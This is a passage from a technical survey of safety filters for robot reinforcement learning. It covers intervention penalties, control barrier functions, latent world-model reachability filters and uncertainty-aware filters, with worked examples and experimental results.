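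This calculation takes little compute, but it assumes that at most one constraint matters at a time. It also predicts only one step ahead, so a heavy robot could reach the limit moving too fast to stop. Dalal and colleagues therefore left a margin at the boundaries. In their simulated tasks, the learner never violated a constraint during training. The violations happened earlier, while the researchers collected 1,000 episodes of random actions per task to train the safety model. An episode ended whenever a random action broke a constraint.

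A trained policy also visits different states from a random one. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for testing safe driving methods, therefore trains the safety model alongside the policy. Dalal and colleagues had found no benefit from continuing to train the safety model in their own tasks.

Because the correction is a formula, a learner can also treat it as the last layer of the policy and calculate how a change in the proposal would change the executed action. Aliasing remains a problem, because raising the proposal from 1.0 to 1.1 still leaves the executed speed at 0.5, so the calculated effect is zero however good the critic is. Markgraf and colleagues compared this approach with treating the filter as part of the world, using four simulated control tasks. With an algorithm whose policy always picks the same action in a given state, treating the filter as part of the world clearly did better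 on three of the tasks. Several runs that learned through the filter never converged. With an algorithm that samples its actions and scores only states, the two approaches are mathematically identical.

### Charging for interventions

A penalty for each correction restores the missing slope. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, subtract

$$\alpha\,\lVert a_{\text{proposed}}-a_{\text{executed}}\rVert^2$$

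from the reward. With $\alpha=1$ and an executed speed of 0.5, a proposal of 0.6 costs 0.01 points, a proposal of 1.0 costs 0.25, and a proposal of 2.0 costs 2.25. The policy now has a reason to slow down, and it gets that reason without a fall.

Krasowski and colleagues tested five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. On average, the penalty produced the highest reward and the fewest interventions, with a higher reward than the unfiltered learners' average. Markgraf and colleagues found that suitable penalties also fixed the runs that learned through the filter. These runs then matched or beat the simpler approach, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

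On a pendulum task, heavier penalties could badly reduce performance. On a navigation task where the best route ran close to obstacles, penalties slightly hurt one of the two algorithms at every weight. A policy penalized for touching the boundary tends to keep away from it, even where staying at the boundary would give the best performance.

Training with the filter on also avoids chattering, in which a policy repeatedly tries to cross a limit and the filter repeatedly corrects it. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues added a filter to a small drone whose policy had trained without one, the drone followed its path poorly. A policy that had trained with the filter and the penalty flew more smoothly and followed the path better. They warn that such a policy may come to depend on the filter, but they consider this dependence harmless as long as the filter stays on.

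### When filtering costs no final performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter can block exploration without limiting how good the policy can become, which researchers had long doubted. Its safety requirement is that the probability of ever reaching a failure state be exactly zero, which is stricter than the cost limit in a CMDP.

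The proof starts from the largest set of states in which some policy can stay forever without failing. For the corridor robot, this set includes every combination of position and speed from which it can still stop in time. An action is safe if every possible next state lies in the set. A perfect filter then meets two conditions:

1. Whatever the policy proposes, the filter's output is a safe action.
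2. If the proposal is already safe, the filter leaves it alone.

In the theorem, "sufficiently permissive" means that the filter meets the second condition. This condition is demanding because the filter may not reject any safe action, even as a precaution.

With such a filter, the theorem has three parts. The robot never leaves the safe set during training. Any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges on the filtered problem. If a policy's return in the filtered problem is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, then its return when run through the same filter is within $\varepsilon$ of that of the best policy that never fails.

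The third part rests on a short argument. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be the action that the filter executes and $Q$ the value of executing an action. Then

$$\sup_{a\in\mathcal A}Q\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big)=\sup_{a\in\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}(s)}Q(s,a).$$

The left side is the best value the policy can get from any proposal, and the right side is the best value of any safe action. They are equal because the filter outputs only safe actions and the policy can get any safe action by proposing it. Aliasing does no harm here because it only means that several proposals lead to the same action.

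The theorem describes what learning converges to and gives no estimate of how long it takes. Convergence also requires the conditions of the original algorithm, such as trying enough different actions, and training with neural networks often fails to meet them. Every episode must start in the safe set, so that set can't be empty, and the world, the reward and the filter must not change. If gusts of wind had no maximum strength, the safe set would be empty, because a gust could blow the robot down the stairs from anywhere.

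### The theorem with a learned filter

The theorem doesn't fully hold when the filter is learned, and Oh and colleagues say that such filters lack its formal guarantee. Which part of it fails depends on the kind of error the filter makes.

A filter that wrongly rejects safe actions can limit how well a policy performs, because the best achievable policy is the best one that uses only actions the filter allows. If the filter caps a robot's speed at 0.4 metres per second, the cap does no harm when the best speed is 0.3, but when the best speed is 0.5, no amount of training can make up the difference.

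False acceptances are worse, because the convergence result still applies and the policy that training converges to can be unsafe. If the filter passes the risky shortcut along the stairwell and the reward counts only deliveries, the optimal policy in the filtered problem takes the shortcut on every trip. A better learning algorithm finds the shortcut more reliably, so the selection effect appears again, this time as a result of optimal learning. Updating the filter during training could correct the mistake, but it would break the assumption that the filter stays the same.

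Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car with sensor readings of 40 to 72 dimensions. Both used the same two learned networks, a safety critic and a fallback policy. One filter relied on the critic's score. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allowed the action only if the car came nearly to a stop without an accident.

In one task the car had to reach a goal among pillars, and in the other it had to circle quickly inside a square of walls. Over five random seeds, the simulating filter allowed no violations in either task. The filter that relied on the critic allowed some, though fewer than Constrained Policy Optimization or an unfiltered learner. The filtered policies earned at least as much final reward as either of those methods. On the circling task, the simulating filter led to clearly higher reward than every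 other method. The theorem doesn't predict this gain, which probably arose because the learner wasted less of its limited training on crashes.

The comparison between the two filters suggests how part of the theorem can still hold when the networks make errors. With the simulation check, a poor fallback policy makes the filter reject more actions but does not make it accept dangerous ones, so the networks' errors reduce performance without reducing safety. This works only if the simulation is accurate, and the car in these tests was itself simulated. The safety networks had also trained for 2 million steps beforehand, compared with 100,000 or 150,000 for the tasks, and the violation counts exclude that earlier training.

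### Taking the filter away

Oh and colleagues recommend keeping the filter permanently. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) instead filters the policy only during training in simulation. A filter is hard to run on a humanoid robot because the robot has little spare computing power and noisy estimates of its own position.

Their filter uses a control barrier function, a function $h$ that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative outside. For every state, some action must satisfy

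$$\dot h\ge-\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The safety margin may therefore shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left of it. If $h$ is the distance to the stairs in metres and $\alpha$ is 1 per second, the robot may approach at 2 metres per second from 2 metres away, but only at 0.5 from half a metre. A robot that obeys this condition continuously never crosses the boundary. In a simulator that moves in small time steps, Yang and colleagues proved that any overshoot vanishes as the steps get shorter. They wrote $h$ by hand, so the safety model here is an engineer's formula.

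When a proposed velocity breaks the condition, the filter substitutes the nearest one that satisfies it. The learner also receives a penalty that grows with the size of the breach and of the correction. In the navigation test, proposing 1.0 when the limit is 0.5 would incur a penalty of about 113 points, while a step at full speed towards the goal earned 20.

Yang and colleagues trained a simulated point robot to reach a goal among obstacles and tested it in 1,000 random layouts. The table gives success rates.

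| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

The second row shows most clearly how a policy can depend on a filter. The policy looks as good as any other with the filter on, but does worse without it than a policy trained with no protection, probably because the unprotected policy had hit some obstacles during training and lost points for it.

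The policy learned nearly all of its obstacle avoidance from the penalty. When policies ran without the filter, those trained with both the filter and the penalty succeeded only 0.8 percentage points more often than those trained with the penalty alone, which is within the chance variation of 1,000 trials. The gap grew to about 4 points, 91.7% against 87.6%, when random disturbances affected the robot's motion. During training, the filter also prevented collisions and sped up learning. Even for the best policy, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1% to 7.3%.

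Yang and colleagues then trained policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot and ran them on it without a filter. When an operator's command would have driven the robot into an obstacle, the robot changed its velocity and avoided the collision. It also climbed stairs 0.3 metres high using joint sensing, whereas under a policy trained without the barrier function it caught its feet and stumbled. These demonstrations didn't include failure counts, so they don't show how often the robot fails.

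### Fewer crashes without foresight

A policy can have fewer accidents because it recognises hazards, as when a humanoid slows down for an obstacle ahead, or for reasons that have little to do with recognising them. Accident counts alone are not enough to distinguish these cases. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) encountered this problem in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* while testing whether an image model could warn a learner before collisions.

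During training, CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a sentence, compared pictures of the simulated car with descriptions of good driving and of imminent crashes. The good-driving score added a small bonus to the reward. The crash score, averaged over thousands of steps, went into the update of the Lagrange multiplier. The policy received ordinary sensor readings, not the pictures, and CLIP's weights stayed fixed.

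An episode counted as a catastrophe if its cost was more than four times the permitted limit. The table compares the finished policies with policies trained with the Lagrangian method alone.

| Test | Lagrangian alone | With CLIP scores | 95% interval for the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, light traffic, small map | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| Driving, medium traffic and map | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
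| Driving, dense traffic, large map | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Reaching a goal among hazards | 13.2% | 12.7% | −3.1 to +1.9 |

The gain in dense traffic is probably real, since nine of ten matched training runs improved. Its size is uncertain because two sets of runs with the same settings differed by about 8 points. The result in light traffic comes from only three runs per method, all of which got worse.

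Tetteh and Fleming then tested whether the scores gave the advance warning that was supposed to produce such gains. On a simulated racetrack, they checked whether the scores rose in the 1 to 40 steps before a collision. They measured the probability that a score was higher at a step shortly before a collision than at another step, so 0.5 means no information. For the crash score, this probability was between 0.20 and 0.45, so the score tended to be lower shortly before a collision.

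All the other scores fell too, and Tetteh and Fleming conclude that none gave a warning. That is a little too strong for the good-driving score, because a useful warning would be a fall in that score before a crash. When a fall counts as a warning, the score's measure is 0.54 to 0.68 after adjusting for differences between episodes. The number of steps since the start of the episode alone gives 0.51 to 0.61, so any warning was weak.

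The policy could hardly have learned anything from the crash score in any case, because averaging over thousands of steps erases the timing. This would be true even of a perfect crash detector. Across 189 training runs, the score also never contributed more than 0.005 to an update in which the typical gap between cost and limit was about 15. Replaying the updates without the score changed the multiplier by at most 0.00036.

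That leaves the reward bonus as the main difference between the two methods in dense traffic. A gate was supposed to apply the bonus selectively, but in separate checks it typically let through 90% to 98% of the bonus. A bonus that hardly varies may mainly reward the car for staying on the road, whatever it does there. The results partly fit this explanation. With the CLIP scores, 28.6% of episodes had no cost and almost no return, compared with 5.2% without them, so some of the improvement may come from cars that barely drove. On the racetrack, no policy finished even the first stage of the route in 1,000 episodes, and average cost rose almost in step with distance travelled, so safer driving could not be distinguished from driving less.

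The policies in dense traffic may still have been able to foresee danger. Tetteh and Fleming tested the scores, not the policies' own reactions, and did not measure advance warning in the driving tests. A policy can learn to anticipate collisions from the ordinary cost signal, as the safety critics of the previous section do. To test this, an experimenter would have to compare policies that cover the same distance and check whether one brakes earlier when a hazard comes into view.

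## Safety filters built on learned world models

Of the filters Oh and colleagues tested, the most reliable one ran each proposed action in an accurate simulator before the car took it. Many everyday tasks have no such simulator because nobody can write down the physics involved, such as how a soft bag, its contents and a robot's gripper move together. A learned world model can replace the simulator by predicting what an action will do before the robot takes it. The filter is then limited by what the world model has learned and by what its compressed representation leaves out.

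### Dangers that nobody can write as equations

For the corridor robot, an engineer can write the danger as a formula, such as a distance to the stairs of less than 0.3 metres, but spilling has no such formula. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, studied a robot arm that picks up an open bag of sweets. A formula for spilling would need the position of every sweet, and the cameras cannot see into the bag. Even with those positions, an engineer would have to work out how the arm, bag, sweets and table act on one another. When the danger is toppling, a rule against contact would forbid much safe behaviour, because a robot that reaches for a block between two others may touch, push and tilt its neighbours as long as neither falls over.

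Yet anyone who looks at a photograph can tell whether there are sweets on the table. Nakamura and colleagues therefore learned the danger from labelled images. Their filter has three learned parts:

- The encoder turns an observation, such as a camera image, into a latent state $z$, which is a much shorter list of numbers. In their simulated tasks, 544 numbers replaced images with tens of thousands of pixel values.
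- The latent dynamics predict the next latent state $z'$ from the current one and an action $a$.
- The failure classifier $\ell(z)$ gives a positive number for a safe state and a negative number for a failure.

The encoder and the dynamics model learn by predicting recordings of the robot. The classifier learns from images labelled as safe or failed. A safe image with score $\ell(z)$ adds $\max(0,\ \delta-\ell(z))$ to the classifier's training error, and a failed image adds $\max(0,\ \delta+\ell(z))$. With $\delta=0.5$, a safe image that scores 0.1 adds 0.4, and one that scores 0.7 adds nothing. Training therefore pushes the scores of safe and failed images apart and stops the classifier from scoring every image as zero.

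### The worst moment on the best path

The classifier recognises a spill only when it has happened, so the filter also needs a way to look ahead. Nakamura and colleagues used Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory for finding the states from which failure is inevitable. It scores a state by the same safety value as *ShieldVLA*, the worst moment on the best available path, but without the discount:

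$$V(z)=\max_\pi\min_{t\ge0}\ell(z_t).$$

Nobody can check every path, but the definition breaks down into single steps. The worst moment on a path is either now or later, so

$$\min_{t\ge0}\ell(z_t)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \min_{t\ge1}\ell(z_t)\Big\}.$$

Nothing the robot does can change $\ell(z)$, because that moment has already come. It can only choose the action that leads to the next state with the highest value. This gives

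$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\Big\}.$$

Suppose the arm has gripped the bag, and the classifier scores the current state at 0.6. The arm can pull sharply or lift slowly. It then makes one more choice, after which the bag's condition no longer changes.

| Action now | Score after it | Next action | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull sharply | 0.5 | Keep pulling | −0.4 |
| Pull sharply | 0.5 | Stop | −0.1 |
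| Lift slowly | 0.3 | Keep lifting | 0.2 |
| Lift slowly | 0.3 | Tilt the bag | −0.2 |

The calculation works backwards from the final scores. After a sharp pull, the better choice, stopping, still ends at −0.1, so the value is $\min\{0.5,-0.1\}=-0.1$. After a slow lift, the better choice ends at 0.2, so the value is $\min\{0.3,0.2\}=0.2$. The value of the current state is $\min\{0.6,\max(-0.1,0.2)\}=0.2$. Every path after the sharp pull ends in a spill, even though the sharp pull looks safer than the slow lift one step ahead, with a score of 0.5 against 0.3.

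At run time, the filter predicts the latent state $z'$ that the proposed action would lead to and applies the rule

$$a_t=\begin{cases}a_t^{\text{task}} & \text{if } V(z')>\varepsilon,\\ a_t^{\text{fallback}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With a threshold $\varepsilon$ of 0, the filter allows the slow lift and blocks the sharp pull. With a threshold of 0.3, which Nakamura and colleagues used on their robot arm, it would block both. The fallback policy takes the action with the highest next value, so it would still choose the slow lift.

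A real robot has far too many possible paths to list in a table. Nakamura and colleagues trained neural networks for the value and the fallback policy by reinforcement learning inside the world model, without further trials on the robot. To make the learning converge, they used a discounted version of the equation:

$$V(z)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z)+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\Big\}.$$

Discounting can hide a future failure. With $\gamma=0.8$, the state after the sharp pull has a value of $0.2\times0.5+0.8\times(-0.1)=0.02$, which would pass a threshold of 0. A higher threshold guards against this and against the numerical errors and delays that Nakamura and colleagues mention.

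### Tests with a car, blocks and sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, using camera images and the car's heading. Three numbers fully describe the car's state, so the researchers could calculate the exact safety value and check the filter against it. The filter wrongly rated 1.4% of unsafe states as safe and 2.7% of safe states as unsafe. A similar filter given the car's true position, its equations of motion and the shape of the obstacle had error rates of 5% and 1%, respectively. In this simple task, with 2,000 recordings of random driving to train the world model, the filter therefore lost little accuracy by working from images.

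In another version, the recordings contained no right turns, which made the filter too cautious: it rated states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. Missing failures make a filter too permissive instead, because a world model trained without any examples of spills has no basis for predicting one.

In the harder block task, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling either. In one recorded failure, the red blocks began to tip at step 14 and had fallen by step 28. The safety value was already negative at step 14, but the classifier flagged only the last image.

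Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with Safety Q-functions, the critic that estimates the probability of failure. Both used the same world model and failure classifier. The table shows the results of 50 runs with each filter.

| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Safety Q-functions, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Safety Q-functions, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
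| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The difference between 20% and 28% is only four runs, so it could be chance. The latent filter's advantage is clearer at the stricter threshold, where Safety Q-functions kept fallen blocks about as rare but stopped the arm from finishing most of its attempts. Even with the latent filter, one run in five ended with a fallen block.

For the physical robot arm, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 attempts to handle the bag of sweets. Of these, 1,000 used random actions, 150 lifted the bag safely and 150 spilled sweets. They then trained a deliberately bad task policy on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end. They had sealed the bag inside, so nothing fell out. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts. With the filter, it spilled them in four attempts, and three of those lost a single sweet. A well-trained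 policy spilled one sweet in total both with and without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it.

The filter also worked for bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed to prevent spills with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised these bags as similar but the dynamics model could not predict how they would move.

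According to its paper, the method has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the value function can each be wrong. Each new safety rule also requires training a new value function. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) works towards filters that take the rule from language instead.

### A filter that loosens as the model improves

Nakamura and colleagues finished training the world model before they trained the filter. A robot that is still learning its task keeps collecting data, which can improve both. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, built a system called Dyna-SAuR that uses this data to loosen the filter step by step. Each round has four steps:

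1. An ensemble of seven neural networks learns to predict the next state from all the data so far.
2. The filter learns inside this model. A simulated run counts as a failure if the robot breaks a safety limit, and also if it reaches a state and action for which the networks disagree too much.
3. The task policy learns behind the filter, partly in the model and partly in the real environment. It loses reward in proportion to the size of each correction.
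4. The new data go into the next round.

Treating uncertainty as failure keeps the robot where the model's predictions are reliable. As data accumulate at the edge of this region, the networks' predictions there converge, and the next filter can allow more actions.

The filter draws a boundary through the space of possible actions and replaces any proposed action on the wrong side with the nearest allowed one. When the only action is a force between −1 and 1 on a cart, the filter network outputs a single number $u$. Its sign gives the direction the filter favours, and its size sets the limit $2|u|-1$. An output of 0.25 allows forces of at least −0.5, and an output of 0.75 only those of at least 0.5. During training, the filter receives 1 point for each step without a failure and loses 100 for a failure. A separate penalty on the size of $u$ discourages unnecessary blocking. When Eisele and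 colleagues removed this penalty, the filter still worked but the task policy received less reward.

The Dyna-SAuR experiments used two simulated robots, with exact state readings instead of images. One was a cart that had to reach a goal near the end of its track while balancing a pole, and the other was a two-legged walker with 17 state variables. The baselines were a Lagrangian method, a method that learns a filter through direct interaction with a simulator, and a model-based method with no safety mechanism. Over ten random seeds, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than any baseline, with at most one failure per seed on the cart task. It obtained the most reward of the safe methods on the cart and about as much as the Lagrangian method on the walker. The method with no safety mechanism obtained more reward on both tasks.

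These counts exclude the data used to train the first model. Dyna-SAuR needed 30,000 steps of this data for the cart and 4 million for the walker. Noisy versions of a balancing controller and a partly trained walking policy collected this data without safety constraints. The baselines received the same amount of data or practice before counting began, so the comparison is fair. But at 60 decisions a second, 4 million steps take more than 18 hours, during which a physical walker could fall many times. Eisele and colleagues note that logged data from any other policy could be used instead.

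Eisele and colleagues also checked whether agreement between the networks was a good sign of accuracy. In the cart task, over the first five rounds, the prediction error was below 0.01 for every tested state and action in the trusted region. The model was also accurate in many places outside the region, so the region was smaller than it needed to be. In the walker task, the reward soon levelled off, and they list the trusted region's slow growth in high-dimensional problems as a limitation.

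A system can also choose at each decision whether to rely on its world model. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025), the robot follows a plan made in the latent space only if the plan's estimated reward is at least as high as that of a separately trained safe policy and its estimated safety cost is no higher.

### Trial and error inside a video model

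The video model in *SafeDojo* has 14 billion parameters and predicts eight frames for every eight actions the policy proposes. A classifier scores the frames for task success. A much smaller network, the safety head, estimates the probability of touching an obstacle at each of the eight steps. The policy makes 16 imagined attempts at the same task, and training reinforces those that do better than the group's average on success and predicted contact combined.

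The safety head evaluates actions using the actions themselves and the latent state before them, not the predicted frames, much like a safety critic with an eight-step horizon. The developers also tried giving it the predicted future. On one test task, this raised the share of runs completed without contact from 48% to 50% but lowered overall completion from 60% to 58%. They suggest that prediction errors accumulate and make the signal noisier.

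The networks learned from collisions that all took place in a conventional simulator. For each group of four tasks, the training set contained 750 attempts with a collision and 750 without. After this initial data collection, SafeDojo's practice caused no further collisions, even in simulation. Training one policy for one of these groups with SafeVLA's method, which practises directly in the simulator, involved 4,282 unsafe attempts.

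The developers then compared seven methods on physical robot arms. They ran each method ten times on each of five tasks, with a box placed in the robot's way. All seven methods started from the same type of vision-language-action model, and none of the robot training data contained unsafe attempts.

| Method | Completed | Completed without contact |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 20% | 10% |
| Imitation plus the filter from *VLSA* | 18% | 16% |
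| Reinforcement learning on task reward | 36% | 14% |
| SafeVLA's method | 40% | 36% |
| World model WMPO, no safety signal | 52% | 18% |
| World model WoVR, no safety signal | 66% | 22% |
| SafeDojo | 76% | 70% |

The world-model methods without a safety signal often completed the task but usually touched the box on the way. This suggests that the learned safety signal, not practice in a world model alone, made SafeDojo's policies safer on the physical arms.

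In simulation, SafeDojo's advantage over SafeVLA's method came mainly from completing more tasks. Averaged over the 16 tasks on the benchmark's first level, SafeDojo's policies hit an obstacle in 27% of episodes and SafeVLA's in 29%. With obstacles in new places, the rates were 26% and 24%. *VLSA*'s filter, which uses an explicit geometric model of the obstacles, had a collision rate of about 18% on the first level but completed only 32% of tasks. SafeDojo's finished policies run without any gate to intervene before a collision.

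### What the encoder leaves out

If an encoder maps two situations to the same latent state, a filter that uses only the latent state has to treat them alike. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) demonstrated this with a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. With an ordinary camera, it failed in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera added, it always succeeded.

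In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that could be empty or full of rice. An ordinary camera can show a spill in progress but not whether the bottle contains anything. Over 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only world model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. When the model also had data from a touch sensor on the gripper, it made this mistake only once.

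Accuracy can overstate how well a classifier detects failures when most examples are safe. Kim and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect overheated wax from the camera's latent representation, and it was right 87% of the time. But most of their examples were safe, and when they gave safe and overheated wax equal weight, the accuracy was 63%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Using infrared images during training made the filter safer but more conservative when it later ran with just the ordinary camera.

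A safety filter can miss unsafe states even when its world model predicts well. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, constructed a system whose latent model is exact and whose latent signals always indicate safety, while the physical state becomes arbitrarily unsafe. No monitor that works from the encoder's output can detect the failure. They also proved that a latent safety certificate can carry over to the real system if the dynamics that the encoder discards are contracting, meaning that differences in them shrink over time. The certificate then needs an extra margin for prediction error and another for how much safety varies among states that the encoder cannot tell apart.

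Merged states can also make a filter too conservative, because it cannot refuse the dangerous ones without also refusing the safe ones. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured this effect in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* by grouping similar pairs of recorded latent states and actions into cells. Suppose one cell contains 40 safe examples, another contains 50 safe and 1 unsafe, and a third contains 10 safe and 30 unsafe. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no unsafe examples has to refuse the last two cells, which contain 60 of the 100 safe examples. Mootz and colleagues call this share, here 60%, the overlap, and proved that no such filter can refuse a smaller share of the safe examples.

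One experiment compared three ways of building a filter for a simulated ball that a planner pushes through a U-shaped maze. A block is placed at random in the maze and is visible only in the camera images. When the filter rejects an action, the ball brakes.

- **Planner's encoder:** the world model trains without safety labels, and the filter's classifier uses its latent state.
- **Joint training:** the safety labels also help to train the world model's encoder.
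- **Separate encoder:** a second, smaller encoder trains on the safety labels alone, and the world model stays unchanged.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers set each threshold by conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to limit the error rate. They took one unsafe action from each of 598 held-out episodes, ranked them by the classifier's risk score and set the threshold at the 11th-lowest score. A new unsafe action from the same distribution then has at most a 2% chance of passing.

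| | Planner's encoder | Joint training | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Unsafe actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe actions accepted when the block is the danger | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Episodes ending in a collision | 4% | 1% | 7% |

The difference comes from whether the encoder keeps information about the block. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The filter on the planner's encoder could not tell any of the pairs apart, although the block was visible in the images. The jointly trained filter distinguished 10% of the pairs, and the filter with a separate encoder distinguished 86%. All three filters accept about 2% of unsafe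 actions overall, but two of them accept a much higher percentage of the actions that lead to collisions with the block.

With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter, while collisions fell from 48% of episodes to 7%. The other two filters had even fewer collisions, probably because they stopped the ball short of a reachable goal in 61% and 68% of episodes, compared with 22% for the separate encoder. The separate encoder's clear advantage is therefore that it is less conservative, but this advantage disappears when the threshold is loose. If the filters are allowed to accept 20% of unsafe actions, all three refuse about 4% of safe ones.

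A separate encoder can recover information that the planner's encoder discards, but not information missing from the sensor data, so it could not have measured the temperature of the wax from images that do not show it. The comparison covers only one maze and one world model. The 2% limit applies to random actions like those in the recordings, whereas a robot in use takes the actions its planner selects. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian leave the extension to those actions for future work.

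## How robot safety filters perform in unfamiliar conditions

A deployed robot soon meets conditions missing from its safety filter's training data, such as a new location, a different floor, changed sensors, or a new safety rule set by its operator. Several groups have built filters that become more cautious in such conditions. How well these filters work depends mostly on the warning signal each one monitors.

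### A predicted jump to safety

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows a basic way that safety filters fail in unfamiliar conditions. It uses a Dubins car, a standard test problem in which a car moves at constant speed and the controller only steers. The car had to avoid a circle and a rectangle. Its world model learned from images, but the car never entered the rectangle in the training data. When the model predicted a run in which it did, the predicted car drove up to the rectangle and then reappeared one step later in a safe place. A filter that learns from this prediction will rate driving into the rectangle as safe.

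In this case, the data lack examples of this action taken in this state, so a useful check has to examine the state and the action together. Checking only whether the predicted state looks familiar would miss the problem, because the model has replaced an unfamiliar situation with a familiar one.

### Treating unfamiliar transitions as failures

The repair that Seo and colleagues propose, called UNISafe, adds an ensemble of five or ten networks that predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. Each network outputs a probability distribution $\hat f_k$, and the uncertainty score is

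$$u=H\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k}\hat f_k\Big)-\frac1K\sum_{k}H(\hat f_k),$$

where $K$ is the number of networks and the entropy $H$ measures how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same wide spread, because the outcome really is random, the two terms are equal and the score is zero. If five networks make equally precise predictions that do not overlap at all, the score is $\log 5$, about 1.6. The score therefore measures epistemic uncertainty and leaves out ordinary noise.

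UNISafe then changes the definition of failure. The classifier's score $\ell(z)$ becomes

$$\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. This is negative whenever the uncertainty exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$, even if the classifier sees no danger. The safety value is computed from this new score in the usual way, so the filter also steers away from states that lead unavoidably to unfamiliar ones. Dyna-SAuR treats disagreement as failure in the same way, but with exact state readings instead of images.

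Seo and colleagues set the threshold using conformal prediction, as Mootz and colleagues do in their maze experiment. The method's guarantee holds if a new error is exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank, so it rarely exceeds a limit that most held-out errors stay below, however accurate the network is. Successive steps of one run are not exchangeable, because each depends on the last, so Seo and colleagues treat each run as one data point. For each held-out run, they find the level that most of its uncertainty scores stay below, then set the threshold above most of these levels.

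Calibrating a safety filter on familiar runs limits false alarms on those runs, but not the share of unfamiliar transitions that the filter accepts, because the calibration data contain no unfamiliar transitions.

In a first test, the world model was trained on 1,000 runs in which the car never entered the forbidden area, so the filter could detect danger only by how unfamiliar a state was. It recognised 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it recognised to 43%. A different detector, which estimates how common an input is in the training data, recognised 87% of unsafe states when given states with actions and 56% when given predicted states alone.

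In the next test, a simulated Franka arm, a common research robot, had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The results in the table cover 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter of Nakamura and colleagues | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
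| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, with noise counted as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe cut failures by ten percentage points compared with the earlier latent filter. Successes rose by about four points and unfinished runs by about six. Separating noise from ignorance matters because counting both, as in the last row, lowered failures slightly further but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished.

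Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe and an earlier latent filter on a physical Franka arm playing the block-stacking game Jenga. The training set had 720 runs, 90 of which ended in failure. The researchers replayed 50 recorded runs in which the tower had collapsed and let each filter intervene. UNISafe prevented more collapses than the earlier filter. When a person controlled the arm, UNISafe let them tilt and pull blocks freely but intervened when the movements became erratic.

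Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even when the transition is familiar. Their guarantee covers only the detection step, not the safety of the whole system.

### When the networks agree and are wrong

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a Dubins car and then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's uncertainty score hardly changed when the car entered the zone, and it stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. A map of the score over positions and headings showed no noticeable difference between the inside and the outside of the zone.

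The likely reason is that the positions and steering commands in the zone were all familiar. Every network had learned the old speed from the same data, so they all made the same error. Disagreement among the networks can reveal gaps in the data but not changes in the world after the data were collected.

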